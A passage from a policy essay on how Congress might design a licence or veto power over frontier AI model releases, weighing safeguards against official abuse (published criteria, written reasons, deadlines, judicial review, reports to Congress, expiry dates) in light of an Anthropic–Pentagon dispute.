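The Constitution also requires due process, which generally means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something to which a person has a right. Mark and Scher consider this a small risk for a licensing law, but advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Once Heron meets the criteria, its developer has a strong claim to a licence if the law requires the agency to approve any model that meets them, but a much weaker claim if the law only allows the agency to do so.

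In the Anthropic dispute, notice might have prevented a mistake. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude worked and that the company could easily have explained it. The Pentagon later reviewed its designation under the 2018 law and confirmed it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). But it was hardly an impartial reviewer, because it had already been defending the decision in two courts for months.

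Federal agencies also need authority from Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, a court won't let an agency use a vague old statute to claim a new power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need a new statute to license models. Commerce's use of export law in June would face a similar objection. Once Congress has granted the power, an agency normally has to give a genuine explanation that fits its evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for adding it seemed contrived.

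The Cato Institute is much less confident that the law will restrain officials. It objects that the executive can now restrict a model without publishing criteria or reasons, setting a threshold of danger or offering a route of appeal. It reports that Michael said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could use the same powers against a model that seems "too woke", and notes that the Federal Trade Commission intends to treat ideological bias in some AI products as a deceptive business practice.

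Most of these objections apply to the unwritten system of 2026, and a statute like the one Mark and Scher describe could answer them. Cato also goes too far in writing that a company can't turn to the courts if the executive publishes no reasons, since Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation by suing. But a statute that a court would uphold can still be abused. Every model has weaknesses, so an official who wants to punish a company can usually find a real one in its model, and a judge who sees it may not ask why the official overlooked the same weakness in a competitor's model.

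### What each safeguard costs

Published criteria make it harder for officials to demand changes to what a model says, because they can refuse to approve Heron only for a listed reason. The criteria should name the dangerous abilities that count and forbid officials to consider political views in a model's output or its developer's public statements. The wording needs to be precise, because courts can read a word broadly. The appeals court read "manipulate" to cover restrictions that Anthropic had announced openly. Making such rules in the usual way takes months. The agency can publish the standard and still keep its test questions secret.

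Written reasons help to expose a false explanation. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates. Judge Lin could compare the two because both were in writing. Preparing written reasons may take a few days, and secret evidence makes them harder to prepare. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence against it before President Obama ordered it to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. Heron's developer could likewise see the unclassified evidence while a judge examined the classified evidence.

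Time limits protect companies from officials who keep asking for one more test instead of refusing approval. If an official stalled Heron for 90 days, the developer would lose about $1.9 billion without receiving a decision it could appeal. A deadline prevents this, though it may force a decision before the testers have finished. The agency could also publish how long each company waited, which would cost almost nothing and show whether the president's critics waited longer than his friends.

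An independent agency would make it harder for a president to order a favour or a punishment for a developer. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect, but voters would also have less influence over the agency when it made an honest mistake. Congress may no longer be able to guarantee protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two other agencies while they challenged their dismissals. When a department wants to restrict a model, Congress could still require people outside that department to assess the danger. Their review would take time, and each additional reader of the evidence would make a leak more likely.

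Requiring a judge's order, as one version of Anthropic's June proposal would, is the strongest protection against retaliation because the government has to prove its case to someone the president can't dismiss. It is also the slowest safeguard, unless the law lets officials act first and then go to court within, say, seven days. The court could protect secret information by working in secret, as a special federal court has done with requests for intelligence surveillance since 1978. But that court usually hears only from the government and has approved nearly every request, so a court for AI models should let the developer's lawyers take part, with security clearances if necessary.

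Reports to Congress help most against hidden favouritism. A confidential list of the models officials had delayed and the partners who got early access would let members notice if only one party's committee was among those partners. Reports sent after a decision wouldn't delay anything, though they would increase the risk of leaks. The reports only work if somebody reads them and objects. Hegseth's six letters left out the explanation that the law required, and Congress didn't ask him for more information. Members of the president's party have less reason to ask, so the minority party's leaders should receive the same reports and be able to demand a reply.

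Expiry dates stop officials from keeping a temporary restriction as a permanent threat. The designation under the 2010 law had no end date. If a restriction on Heron ended after 45 days unless officials produced new evidence, they couldn't leave it in place while they bargained over something else. But a dangerous model might return to the market because an official submitted the evidence late. The licensing law itself could also expire after a few years, so that Congress would have to review how officials had used it.

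The safeguards work best together. Judge Lin needed both the written record and the legal criteria to decide that Hegseth had acted unlawfully, and her temporary order limited the damage while she decided. If Congress had to choose among them, written reasons and early review by a judge would probably prevent the most abuse for the least delay. Reports and internal assessments are also useful, but an official who has already decided can complete them as a formality.

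### Would it be safer not to create the power?

One answer to these dangers is to give officials no veto, since they can't abuse a power they don't have. A licensing law would also outlast the people who wrote it, so legislators who trust this president with a veto, or expect to trust the next one, would be giving it to every later president as well.

However, officials can use other laws. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its voluntary framework, but ten days later Commerce used export controls to take two models off the market. Hegseth used procurement laws that Congress had written mainly to guard against foreign sabotage, and threatened to use a law meant for securing essential supplies. According to Cato, Michael says the executive has many more tools. The Center for American Progress argues that ruling out mandatory licensing therefore left the president with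 informal control and no rules for using it.

Informal pressure is also harder to challenge. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, there was no order for a court to review. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone's speech, but a plaintiff has to show that a request was really a threat. Anthropic could show this in California partly because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company in public posts. An official could have made the same threat by telephone and left no evidence.

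A formal veto might still make things worse if Congress added it to existing powers without narrowing them. An official who failed to justify a stop order against Heron could send an export letter instead. The FRONTIER Act would rule that out for imminent catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't have affected the Pentagon's designations, which were made for a different reason. Congress would also need to narrow the older laws, for instance by requiring evidence of hostile intent before officials can call an American supplier a security risk. The Pentagon would still be free to buy whichever model it preferred.

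A veto is also less open to abuse if the government has to issue an order to stop a release, rather than approve every release. If every release needed approval, an official could punish a company by doing nothing, and a developer with several models a year would need the government's goodwill each time. To issue a stop order, an official has to act, sign a document and defend it. However, stop orders give weaker protection against a dangerous model that nobody notices in time.
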